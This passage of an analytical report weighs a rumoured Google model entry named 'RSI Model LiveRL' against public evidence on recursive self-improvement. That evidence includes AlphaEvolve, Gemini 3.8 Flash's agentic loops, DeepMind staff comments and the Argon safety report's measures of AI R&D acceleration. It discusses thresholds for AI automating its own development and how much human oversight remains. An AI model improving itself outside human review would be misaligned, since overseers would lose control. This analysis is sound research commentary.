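新智元 translates "LiveRL" with the standard Chinese term for *online* reinforcement learning (RL), which blurs the distinction between online RL and learning from live users. In technical writing, online RL usually means that the model makes fresh attempts during training instead of learning from a fixed collection of old ones, which doesn't require users. A related term, "on-policy", means that the attempts come from the current version of the model. Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think,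 On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*, an interview with Yi Tay, who led model training for Google's Gemini Deep Think, covers on-policy RL. Its introduction describes Google DeepMind's shift from research on model architecture to reasoning driven by RL. If "LiveRL" meant online RL in this sense, it would describe something the laboratory does all the time.

Some evidence supports the more exciting reading. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said Google was actively exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild" after training. An experiment called LiveRL would be a natural result of that interest. But Hassabis was describing a research question, and no Google publication is known to use the term "LiveRL" or to describe a Gemini model that learns from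 its users in this way.

"Live" also has an established meaning in Google's model names. Google's *Gemini models* includes "gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview", which handles voice and video conversations with little delay, and in June 2026 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which translates speech in near real time. LiveRL could therefore be RL for a voice model, although "rsi" would be an odd label for that. Or "live" might only mean that the training run was still going and the entry pointed to its latest checkpoint. Nobody has publicly explained "LE" or "ns" either. Live reinforcement learning is only a reasonable guess at the meaning.

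### Why a model that keeps learning is not designing its successor

Even if the guess is right, live RL is different from recursive self-improvement (RSI). Axios equates the two by giving RSI as the technical name for models that learn as they go, and many people on X seem to have equated them too.

Suppose that, in the programming example, the model improves until all eight attempts pass. The average score is now 1, and subtracting it from each attempt's score leaves zero, so the model can't learn anything more from that problem. Somebody has to find harder problems and a reliable way to score the answers, and may eventually have to improve the learning method or the model's design. Users of a live system supply new problems, but the loop is recursive only if the model does the rest of that work itself.

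The Information's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* makes a similar distinction. Researchers can already use a model's own answers to update its weights, but "true RSI" would repeatedly improve the software and training processes that produce the improvements. Sekhon, the executive in the headline, thought RSI would probably arrive within a couple of years, so he evidently did not think Google had it yet. His remarks seem to predate Lyra's post, because the article describes Oriol Vinyals as his DeepMind colleague, and 新智元 lists Vinyals among the researchers who had left by mid-September.

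RL could still be part of such a loop. If the task were AI research, with a reward for something such as training a small model well, RL would make the model better at the work that produces its successors. "RSI Model LiveRL" would be a sensible name for an early attempt at that. People could still be choosing the tasks, checking the results and deciding what went into Gemini.

Google's researchers also use "RSI" for much more modest projects. In late September, Google Cloud's AI researchers and three universities released RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement. According to Le Fil IA's *Google Research publie RRSI en open source* (2026), RRSI lets an AI agent rewrite its own "harness" (the prompts, tools and memory around the model) without changing the model's weights. The agent improved mostly on the benchmark that guided the rewriting. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model,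 its score on that benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, rose from 64.6 to 78.7, while its score on SWE-bench Verified, which played no part in choosing the changes, rose from 76.8 to 79.0.

In November, a paper by Google and Pennsylvania State University added a log of why the AI had made each change to a harness, so that a different model could take over the work. 虎嗅网's *谷歌论文发布CRSI框架与SIM自我改进记忆，Gemini可继承Claude Opus经验持续递归自我改进* (2026) ("Google Paper Introduces the CRSI Framework and SIM Self-Improvement Memory") reports that Gemini's score on a set of office tasks rose from 68.41 to 84.75 when it inherited a harness and log from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The improvement is again in the harness, although the article, which 新智元 wrote, has a headline announcing that Google had achieved RSI internally.

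Neither project explains the name in the screenshot, because a new harness around an existing model shouldn't need a separate model entry. But they show that "RSI" in a Google project's name can mean little.

### Where the name could have come from

Only 新智元's article and its reprints appear to include the name. cnBeta covered the rumor the same day without mentioning the name. A shortened reprint of 新智元's article that evening went further than the original by stating that the model was itself recursive self-improvement, but its only evidence was the same screenshot. No outlet has reported that a second person found the entry.

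That is what one would expect if Lentils or someone else made up the name. A joker needed only the public format, the usual limits and the recent news that Sergey Brin was pushing Google toward RSI. If Lyra's congratulation came first, it also supplied the theme. The unexplained "LE" and "ns" count slightly against a joke because they add nothing to it, though a careful forger might include them for realism. Lyra's complaint about canceled keys is weak evidence because it is unclear whether Lentils had used the same keys, or any keys.

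If the entry was real, it may have been a placeholder. "RSI Model" is a very generic name, and a team could have reserved it and ten numbered slots before it had anything to put in them. The name would then show only that somebody at Google was planning work on RSI, which was already publicly known.

A real experiment seems more likely than an empty placeholder, because people usually create model entries to use them. 新智元 mentions a DeepMind researcher, Sicong Jiang, who works on RSI agents, so at least one person there would have found "rsi" an ordinary label. A team might create ten numbered entries to compare ten training settings, or to repeat one setting ten times and see how much the results varied by chance. Koray Kavukcuoglu said in November that RSI had contributed to Gemini's progress, which must have involved many experiments. His statement is consistent with this being one of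 them, but equally consistent with Lentils having invented this one.

A working closed loop could have produced the same entry, but nothing in the entry points to a loop rather than an experiment run by people. Google's later account was also more modest. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop ran on its own. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that AI agents, under human supervision, controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. Google could be keeping a more advanced system secret, but "RSI Model" would then have been a careless name for it, especially at a company that, as Pearl reported, had used the uninformative code name "Skimaki" for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

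On the popular reading, the screenshot is evidence of a closed loop only if Google's API really returned the entry, "LiveRL" meant learning while in use, and the model was also changing its own training without people. If each of these has a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Fifty percent is generous for the last one, because nothing in the listing supports it.

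## What had Google already said about AI improving its own models?

Google had been writing publicly about Gemini speeding up its own training for almost 16 months before Lyra's post. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gave the first detailed account. It describes a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini to search for better algorithms.

### How AlphaEvolve works

A person starts by giving AlphaEvolve a program that works, however badly, and marking the parts that may change. The person also writes a scoring program, which runs each new version and returns numbers that show how good it is. From there the search is automatic:

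1. AlphaEvolve picks one program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It sends them to Gemini in a prompt, along with their scores and a request for an improvement.
3. Gemini replies with edits that specify which lines to take out and what to put in their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and a promising one becomes the starting point for further edits.

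The database favors high-scoring programs but also keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't narrow to one approach too early. AlphaEvolve can run new programs on easy tests before hard ones, which saves computing power on programs that fail. In 2025 it used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers whose multiplication takes up much of the work in AI. It developed one program through 15 rounds of small changes. AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than a method from 1969 required.

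AlphaEvolve searches without a person proposing, testing or selecting anything. This makes the search a closed loop, but it changes a program and leaves Gemini unchanged. A person also decides what counts as better, which can be the hard part. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions.

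### What it did for Google

One of AlphaEvolve's first practical successes was in Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of processing power can't take another job, even if half its memory is free. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the fraction of the machine's free processing power that the job needs, and *m* is the fraction of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free has *m* = 0.125 and scores −4.875. Borg picks the machine with the higher score, so the job goes to the first, which then has exactly enough room for another job like it. The second machine would have had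 56 gigabytes left but only 2 processors to use them.

Novikov and colleagues tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google then adopted it everywhere. Measurements afterward showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, which Google could use for anything, including AI research.

The result most relevant to recursive self-improvement is that AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's training. It improved a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip very efficiently, in this case matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve searched for better ways to divide large multiplications into pieces, using half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers needed, and Novikov and colleagues checked that the improvement carried over to the other half. The kernel became 23 percent faster on average, and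 Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent.

The two figures differ so much because the kernel was only a small part of training. The white paper doesn't give its share, but anyone can work it out:

share of training time × fraction of kernel time saved = fraction of training time saved

If "23 percent faster" means that the kernel took 23 percent less time, it had accounted for 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3 percent, of training time. If it means that the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, it saved 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7 percent, of its own time and had accounted for 5.3 percent of training time. By Amdahl's law, even reducing the kernel's time to zero would have shortened training by only about 5 percent.

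A 1 percent cut in training time saves about 22 hours on a 90-day run. That is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but such gains compound slowly. Ten cuts of that size would reduce training time by less than 10 percent. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said they took months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

The saving in engineers' time was much larger. According to the white paper, tuning a kernel like this had taken several months, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published with the white paper, gives the old figure as weeks, so the size of the speedup is uncertain. The speedup also applies only to this kind of task.

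Novikov and colleagues did find one part of a recursive loop. When they removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, they found that it did worse with only a small language model. A better Gemini should therefore make a better AlphaEvolve, which could then make the next Gemini cheaper to train. They also suggested training new models on what AlphaEvolve had found, which might make the models themselves more capable.

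Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced in December that Google Cloud was offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions similar open-source systems built outside Google, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

In May 2026 the AlphaEvolve team published an update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). By then Google was regularly using the system to help design its next Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains Gemini. One of the circuits it proposed went into the chips. In two days, it also found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. These successes are hand-picked, and the update gives no count of failures and no new figure for Gemini's training time. It does show the system moving from a trial to routine use in both hardware and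 software.

### What Google wrote about Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash and a version of the model for cybersecurity on 2 September 2026. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google wrote that "long-running agentic loops designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models" had further accelerated both releases. Lyra's followers later seized on this statement. In an agentic loop, an AI agent does some work, checks the result and uses it to decide what to do next, perhaps for hours or days without stopping.

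Google had used similar language before, but about smaller projects. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, an article for Fortune (Shao, 2026), compares three examples. In May, Google described a "self-improvement loop" in which two agents built and played a game. In August, it described three agents helping to train a robotics model. In September, the loops were working on Gemini itself.

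In that sentence, Google does say that AI agents evaluated Gemini models and helped refine them, and that it thought this had sped up the work.

But the sentence leaves out nearly everything needed to call this a closed loop. "Refine" could mean adjusting the model's weights, writing new practice problems for reinforcement learning, cleaning up training data or fixing bugs in the training code. People may have approved every change. Google's description would fit an agent that tried 50 training settings overnight and left the best five for a team to review in the morning. "Recursively" may only mean "again and again", since Google didn't say that the refined model had run the next round.

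It is also unclear how much the loops helped. In its next sentence, Google attributed the gains in coding and reasoning to "a number of innovations", but named only one, training in cybersecurity. Further down, it attributed the model's performance to a design choice, saying that Gemini 3.8 Flash "works harder" by taking extra reasoning steps and using its tools repeatedly.

Independent evidence supports that last explanation. According to Shao, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that at the high reasoning setting Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 30 percent more output per task than 3.7 Flash and cost about 40 percent more, even though Google charged the same price per token. A model can score better by working longer on each question. To measure what the loops added, Google would have to train the same model with and without them, but the post contains no such comparison. Novikov and colleagues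 had done a similar test on the parts of AlphaEvolve.

新智元 read far more into the sentence. Its article suggests that Google may already have achieved RSI and then used it to raise Gemini's version number by 0.1. The article later describes the loops as "distilling" the models. Distillation is a technique for training one model on another's answers, and Google's post doesn't mention it.

新智元 also contrasted Google with its rivals, whose AI it said only assisted researchers. But according to the same article, OpenAI had said in July that its GPT-5.6 Sol model could help post-train a smaller model and save researchers weeks, which sounds a lot like what Google described.

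### How good was the model?

If a powerful self-improvement loop had produced Gemini 3.8, one might expect it to stand out. Its results were good, especially for its price:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Turn a short request into a working change to existing software | About 74%, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 |
| HLE-Verified | Answer hard questions that take several steps of reasoning | 54.9% |
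| CyberGym (Cyber version) | Find security flaws | 86.2%, ahead of some much larger models |
| CWE-Bench (Cyber version) | Repair security flaws | 47.2%, against 47.8% for a leading rival |
| Google's internal test (Cyber version) | Find flaws in code in 20 programming languages | Above 70% |

Plumb (2026) reported the CyberGym figure in *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, and Shao reported the DeepSWE result from independent tests. On DeepSWE, Gemini did about as well as Opus at a fifth of the cost, averaging $2.36 per task compared with $11.84.

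The model was less impressive across a wider range of abilities. It ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's overall index, though no other Google model ranked higher. 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 3.8 Flash，强化Agent与编程能力，三周内第三次迭代* (2026) ("Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash, Strengthening Agents and Coding, in Its Third Iteration in Three Weeks") describes a test in which models had to build a scene of New York City. Gemini planted six trees, compared with Opus 5's 1,840, and ignored several explicit instructions.

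None of this rules out a self-improvement loop, because a new one might need several rounds before it affected rankings, and a company that starts behind can improve quickly and still be behind. But the scores are what one would expect from a well-made small model, whether people or an AI had made it.

### Three releases in six weeks

The speed of the releases was more unusual than the scores. Going by the 106 days in Shao's headline, the first of the four Flash models came out around 19 May. Gemini 3.6 Flash followed about nine weeks later, in late July. *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) announced the next model about three weeks after that, on 13 August, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came 20 days later.

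The pace jumped once, in the summer, and then roughly held. Google could have switched on a loop that does in three weeks what used to take nine, or it could equally have moved people and chips to its smaller models. There are only three gaps, and the last two are nearly equal, so there is no sign yet that cycles keep getting shorter.

Three weeks might be enough because Google apparently trained an existing model further, without repeating the long main run. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), lists the model as based on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Extra training on a small model can be much shorter than the three months that 新智元 assumed.

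The Wall Street Journal's sources, as summarized by Shao, said that the smaller Flash models also take less computing power to modify, so several teams can test different ideas at once. Changing the larger Pro models uses far more chips and, according to 虎嗅网, requires coordination between teams. Google had a business reason to favor Flash as well. It was short of computing power, and demand for its models had risen from 16 billion to about 22 billion tokens a minute in a single quarter.

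The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro is evidence against the RSI explanation. According to the Journal, Google had discarded several versions of this larger model because they didn't improve enough on Flash. If Google had found a general way for AI to improve AI, it should have helped with the flagship too. Shao suggests that the loops may work better on small models. Flash may also have been improving so fast that Pro no longer looked worth releasing, which would count slightly in favor of the loops.

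### What DeepMind's researchers wrote

Two people at Google DeepMind publicly used the term RSI about Gemini 3.8 Flash before Lyra did. On the day the model came out, the researcher Yao Shunyu (also written Shunyu Yao) posted on X that it was "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI". Sicong Jiang wrote, according to 新智元's Chinese translation, that this was what it looks like when the RSI flywheel begins to compound, and that more milestones were on the way.

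These comments are the best public evidence that the sentence in the blog post was more than marketing. Both researchers were in a position to know something about how the model was made, and both thought RSI was the right name for it. Jiang made the stronger claim, since each gain in a compounding flywheel makes the next one easier, which is close to acceleration. Yao jokingly conceded that the model itself was only a small step.

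Neither comment, as reported, included a measurement or described what the agents had done. People who work on a project often rate it more highly than others do, particularly on launch day. Only weeks earlier, their colleague Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, had described true RSI as still to come. The three may well have agreed about the facts but meant different things by the term.

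### Brin's push

In August, Cai (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had been using his influence to steer resources toward particular areas, including RSI. Brin holds no executive title, but few people at Google are likely to refuse his requests for chips. Cai describes RSI as the point at which the technology can improve without human intervention, a much higher bar than Google's June paper *From AGI to ASI* sets.

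That part of the story rests on one anonymous source, and Google declined to answer questions about it. 新智元 made it sound firmer by merging it with an all-staff meeting in April, where Brin supposedly called for resources to go to RSI across the board. In Cai's report, Brin told the April meeting that DeepMind had to move faster. The report treats the remark about RSI separately and gives RSI only as an example of the areas Brin favored.

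According to Shao's summary of a report in The Information, Google set up a "strike team" in April to improve Gemini's coding, with Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu directly involved. Brin told employees that better coding was a step toward AI that could improve itself, and he wanted Google's models to become the "primary developers" of its code. This reasoning makes sense because much AI research consists of writing and running programs.

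According to 新智元's retelling of a 9 September Business Insider article, Brin worked in a converted office kitchen at Google's headquarters, at a U-shaped table next to Kavukcuoglu, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came by several times a week. One employee said the kitchen existed to get around company politics. Brin had arranged for the Gemini team to get chips outside the normal process. Google was also recording how some of its employees wrote code to train Gemini on it.

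Brin was in a hurry because Google had fallen behind. Cai reported that Gemini 3 briefly took the lead in November 2025 before Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it. In internal tests, the delayed flagship trailed in areas such as coding. Cai's sources blamed a shortage of computing power, Google's bureaucracy and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders.

On 5 August, Google replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind with his deputy, Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis, who had pursued a wider range of science than rival laboratories did, became its chair. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical leads, left at the same time. Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing the development of Google's models for more than a year. The change can hardly explain a model that came out four weeks later, but it formally put Kavukcuoglu, an ally of Brin, in charge of the whole laboratory.

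All this makes it more likely that Google was working hard on RSI, and somewhat more likely that it had made progress. Google also had a motive to talk up the subject. It was behind on the rankings and spending heavily, so it would probably want investors to focus on how fast it was improving. Sekhon called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on AI, according to The Information. He also admitted that current revenue could not justify that spending and warned of a possible "air pocket", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

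### How much of the hint was already public?

Yao had linked RSI to a Google model nine days before Lyra did, without a code and in a tone that was already congratulatory.

People took Google's sentence about loops seriously before the leaked model name appeared, although 新智元 claims that hardly anyone did. Shao's article, published the day after the release, quotes the sentence and discusses RSI at length. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese financial site that carried 新智元's article, had run a headline on 3 September calling Gemini 3.8 a big step toward RSI. About three hours before Lyra posted, *Fundador do Google retorna à empresa para tentar "salvar" o Gemini* ("Google Founder Returns to the Company to Try to 'Save' Gemini") (Fischer, 2026) also told Brazilian readers that Brin had returned to intensive work on the model.

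Lyra later more or less conceded the point by sending people to Google's blog, which was a good guide to Google's direction. Brin said in October that the Flash models had already shown AI helping to build its successors, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声：AI正开始“自己造自己”* (2026) ("Google's Brin Speaks Out: AI Is Starting to 'Build Itself'").

If Lyra knew on 11 September that people no longer took part in Google's loop for improving its models, or that the gains were growing with each round, that would have been news, but Lyra never said either.

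## Did Google's own measurements show AI speeding up its research?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, a month after Lyra's post, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). It also found that AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved. Google published a companion post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, the day the model began reaching Gemini app users.

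The first finding is about "end-to-end" research, meaning the whole process from an idea to a finished model, so a single step could have become ten times faster without contradicting it. The word "significant" is even vaguer, because the finding could mean either that research had not sped up or that it had sped up by too little for Google to measure.

Argon's model card is consistent with the report. Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), the card lists the levels for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research as "CCL not reached". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of the main AI companies' rules, quotes Google's 2025 definition of the acceleration level. A model reaches that level if its use in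 AI development has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Google links that level to stronger security, which gave it a reason not to find an acceleration, but finding one could also impress investors. Its motives are therefore a poor guide to whether the finding is right, and the measurements matter more. An account of them by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, covers the code that AI writes, the code changes that agents make, a test of research engineering, and an index of how capable Google's models are.

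### How much of the work AI does

Belfield says AI writes more than 75 percent of Google's production code, the code that runs its products and services. That share had grown quickly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, cited a figure of 50 percent for new code at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

虎嗅网 reports a higher figure from Google's safety report, saying that AI was the main author of 91.3 percent of code changes inside DeepMind by September. Both figures can be right, because the lower one is a share of code and the higher one is a share of changes. Suppose programmers make ten changes of 100 lines each, and AI writes 80 lines in nine of them and 30 in the tenth. AI is then the main author of 90 percent of the changes but has written 750 of the 1,000 lines, or 75 percent. The figures may also differ because DeepMind is only one part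 of Google.

Agents working mostly alone do much less. Programmers usually submit a code change as a "pull request", which others can check before it joins the main code. Agents' share of pull requests rose from 7.5 percent in April 2026 to 11.9 percent in September, according to Belfield. 虎嗅网 explains that these figures count pull requests for which people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. Someone could have chosen the task and corrected the agent once, and the change would still count as autonomous.

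The other 88.1 percent includes any change that took three short instructions and any that a person wrote alone, so 虎嗅网 goes too far in concluding that this group still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite core parts. But the gap between 75 percent and 11.9 percent suggests that AI at Google usually writes code while a person directs it.

The agents' share grew by more than half in five months. If it keeps gaining 0.9 percentage points a month, agents will make half of all pull requests in 2030, but if it keeps growing by the same proportion, they will reach half at the start of 2028. Two measurements aren't enough to distinguish these paths. The share also doesn't measure how important the changes were, because a request that corrects a spelling mistake in a comment counts as much as one that changes how Gemini learns.

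*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Google engineers left Argon to work unattended for 11 hours on the company's toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit has about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 tests, and Argon's task was to find out what made it slow. Argon cut the time the toolkit needed to prepare long sessions by about 40 percent. Two of its optimizations shipped, and the engineers rejected four others in review. Statistics on accepted code would omit the four rejected optimizations and the time people spent reviewing them.

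### Why AI-written code may not speed up research much

Researchers do many things besides writing code, so Amdahl's law applies. Suppose coding takes up 30 percent of research time and AI removes 75 percent of it. The other 70 percent stays the same:

time needed = 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.25) = 0.775

speed = 1 / 0.775 = 1.29

A project that used to take 100 days now takes 77.5, so research goes 1.29 times as fast. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 70 days, which is 1.43 times as fast as the original pace. Moving from 75 percent AI-written code to 100 percent would therefore save Google only 7.5 more days.

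Even 1.29 is probably too high for a company where AI writes 75 percent of the code. The company saves less than 75 percent of its coding time, because people have to tell the AI what to write and check the results. If that work took up a third of the time saved, the project would take 85 days and research would go only 1.18 times as fast.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. They put writing and debugging code under designing experiments, where AI tools have improved most clearly. They also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But there is little data on how well AI can monitor a large training run, which experienced people do partly by rules of thumb.

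The calculation might also underestimate AI's contribution, because it assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. When code is quick to write, someone who used to test two versions of an idea can test twenty and keep the best. The project may take just as long but produce a better result. Computing power then becomes the limit. 虎嗅网 mentions an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI computing, that even if algorithm design and coding became 1,000 times faster, communication delays, power grids and chip production would still limit overall progress.

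### Argon's score on research tasks

Google RE-Bench tests models directly on 74 machine-learning engineering tasks. Argon completed about half of them (around 37), while Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 27 percent (20). With 74 tasks, chance would typically shift the difference between two models by about 8 percentage points, so a 23-point difference is very unlikely to be luck.

The improvement is large for models released seven weeks apart, but Argon is also larger than 3.7 Flash. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from what Google learned in those weeks and how much came from model size.

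OpenAI has published a similar measure. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) ("Why Is Gemini Suddenly Good Again?") reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research and development tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The two companies' tests differ, so the scores can't be used to rank them, but agents at both were failing about half the time.

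An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a researcher who can spot the failures and try again, but it is much less useful alone. If a project needs five tasks in a row, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the agent will complete all five only about 3 percent of the time. This is one reason people can remain essential even as AI does more of the individual tasks.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, not finding and ranking ideas. They treat such tests as an early sign of what AI might automate. The tests don't measure how much time a company saves.

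### The General Capability Index

The strongest evidence for Google's first finding is its General Capability Index (GCI), because it measures the results of research instead of the work that goes into it. If AI were speeding up research a lot, Google's models should be improving faster than before. The index gives each model one score, which Google DeepMind calculated from 123 models' results on 92 benchmarks.

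Combining the benchmarks is necessary because no single one stays useful long enough to measure several years of progress. A test that was hard in 2024 may be too easy for every new model, and a test made in 2026 would have been far too hard for the old ones. Covering every model on every benchmark would also require 11,316 results, and companies rarely run old models on new tests.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way around this, which is to place models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model gets a number for its ability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty. In a simple version of the method:

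expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50 percent. A model one point more able scores 73 percent, and a model two points more able scores 88 percent. If model A scores 73 percent on an old test and model B scores 88 percent, B is one point more able than A. If B then scores 50 percent on a new test and model C scores 73 percent, C is one point more able than B. C is therefore two points more able than A, although A and C never took the same test. The real calculation fits all the available scores at once. Google's formula may differ, but any such index depends on overlapping results like these.

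The scores have no meaning on their own. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates a similar score to track AI prices, notes that the zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 0.5 in late 2024, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.9 in September 2026. The newer model isn't necessarily about six times as capable, because Google could add 10 to every score without changing anything. The relevant figure is the rate of increase, which was 2.4 points in roughly two years, or 0.1 a month.

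Argon scored 3.3. When Google announced it at the end of September, the trend had reached about 3.0, so Argon was about 0.3 points above it. The trend was rising by 0.1 points a month, which put Argon about three months ahead.

Google did not attribute those three months to automation. One reason is its second finding, that AI had automated only some components of research and people were still needed for the rest. A single model above the line is also weak evidence of a new trend, especially when it differs from its predecessors in another way that could explain its score.

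### Comparing large models with small ones

The trend runs from a Pro model to a Flash model, and Google then compares it with Argon, which, like the Pro model, is above the Flash class. Argon came out 28 days after Gemini 3.8 Flash and scored 0.4 points higher, a gain that normally takes four months. Comparing only those two models, without accounting for the difference in class, would make Google's research seem to have suddenly become more than four times as fast.

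The choice of comparison matters just as much in Artificial Analysis's own index. Argon scored 53, compared with 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the Flash class, which was more than seven months older. Google gained 12 points in four weeks if measured from the small Flash model, but about 3 points a month if measured from the earlier large model. Google had been improving its methods throughout those seven months without releasing a large model that used them, so the improvement appeared all at once.

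Size alone could account for Argon's position on Google's index. If a large model scored 0.3 points more than a Flash model made at the same time with the same methods, the trend for large models would go from 0.5 in late 2024 to 3.3 at the end of September 2026, or about 0.11 points a month. The trend for small models would rise from 0.2 to 2.9 over the same period, at almost exactly the same rate. Both trends would be straight lines, and Argon would fall on the one for large models. The 0.3 is invented, but Google could estimate the true figure from large and small models that it trained around the same time.

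As with Gemini 3.8 Flash, longer reasoning may account for part of Argon's gain. Artificial Analysis found that Argon generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task, more than twice as many as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the same overall score.

### Could the index miss a speedup?

If AI had made Google's research 20 percent faster for six months, and the index had risen in proportion, progress would have gone from 0.10 to 0.12 points a month. The extra 0.02 points a month would have added up to 0.12 points, less than half of Argon's distance from the line, so the index could not have detected the speedup.

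| Speed of research | Extra points after six months | Extra points after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1.29 times as fast (the coding example) | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Twice as fast | 0.60 | 1.20 |

The third row is a problem for Google's finding, because a 50 percent speedup that lasted six months would have put a model exactly where Argon is. Research that went twice as fast from the beginning of July would have had the same result, since three extra months of progress at 0.1 points a month also add 0.3 points. The index can't distinguish either speedup from a larger model with no speedup.

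More data would help, but slowly. Suppose models typically fall 0.2 points above or below the trend, and Google wants to see a difference of twice that before concluding that research has sped up. Research that was 20 percent faster would take 20 months to produce a difference of 0.4 points in a single model, and research that was twice as fast would take four months. Google could get an answer sooner by averaging several models or by accepting a smaller difference, but accepting a smaller difference would produce more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a method for detecting accelerations from its combined scores, which raised many false alarms on artificial data.

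Better research also takes time to produce a better model. According to DeepTech, Kavukcuoglu said in November that each generation of Gemini has at least a year of research behind it, and that six or seven months earlier his team had chosen the directions that were now producing results. If agents started making a big difference in the summer of 2026, much of the benefit would appear only in models released after Argon.

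A single score may also hide an uneven speedup. *Frontier Lag* (2026) warns that any such index reduces a profile of many abilities to one number. Automated research will probably help first with skills that a computer can score, such as programming. If progress doubled on a tenth of the benchmarks and stayed the same on the others, a simple average would rise only 10 percent faster.

The index is much better at ruling out large, lasting accelerations. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic that the company commissioned from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and it attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. A year like that at Google would have added 1.2 points to the trend, four times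 Argon's lead, and Google's researchers would almost certainly have noticed.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic was that far ahead. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, supposedly because it could help competitors. The estimate also matters for Anthropic's own safety rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* explains that these rules set the threshold at twice the rate of progress expected without significant AI contributions. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling. Google's definition doesn't give a number for "substantially accelerating", so Google and its critics could look at the same index and disagree about whether it met the definition.

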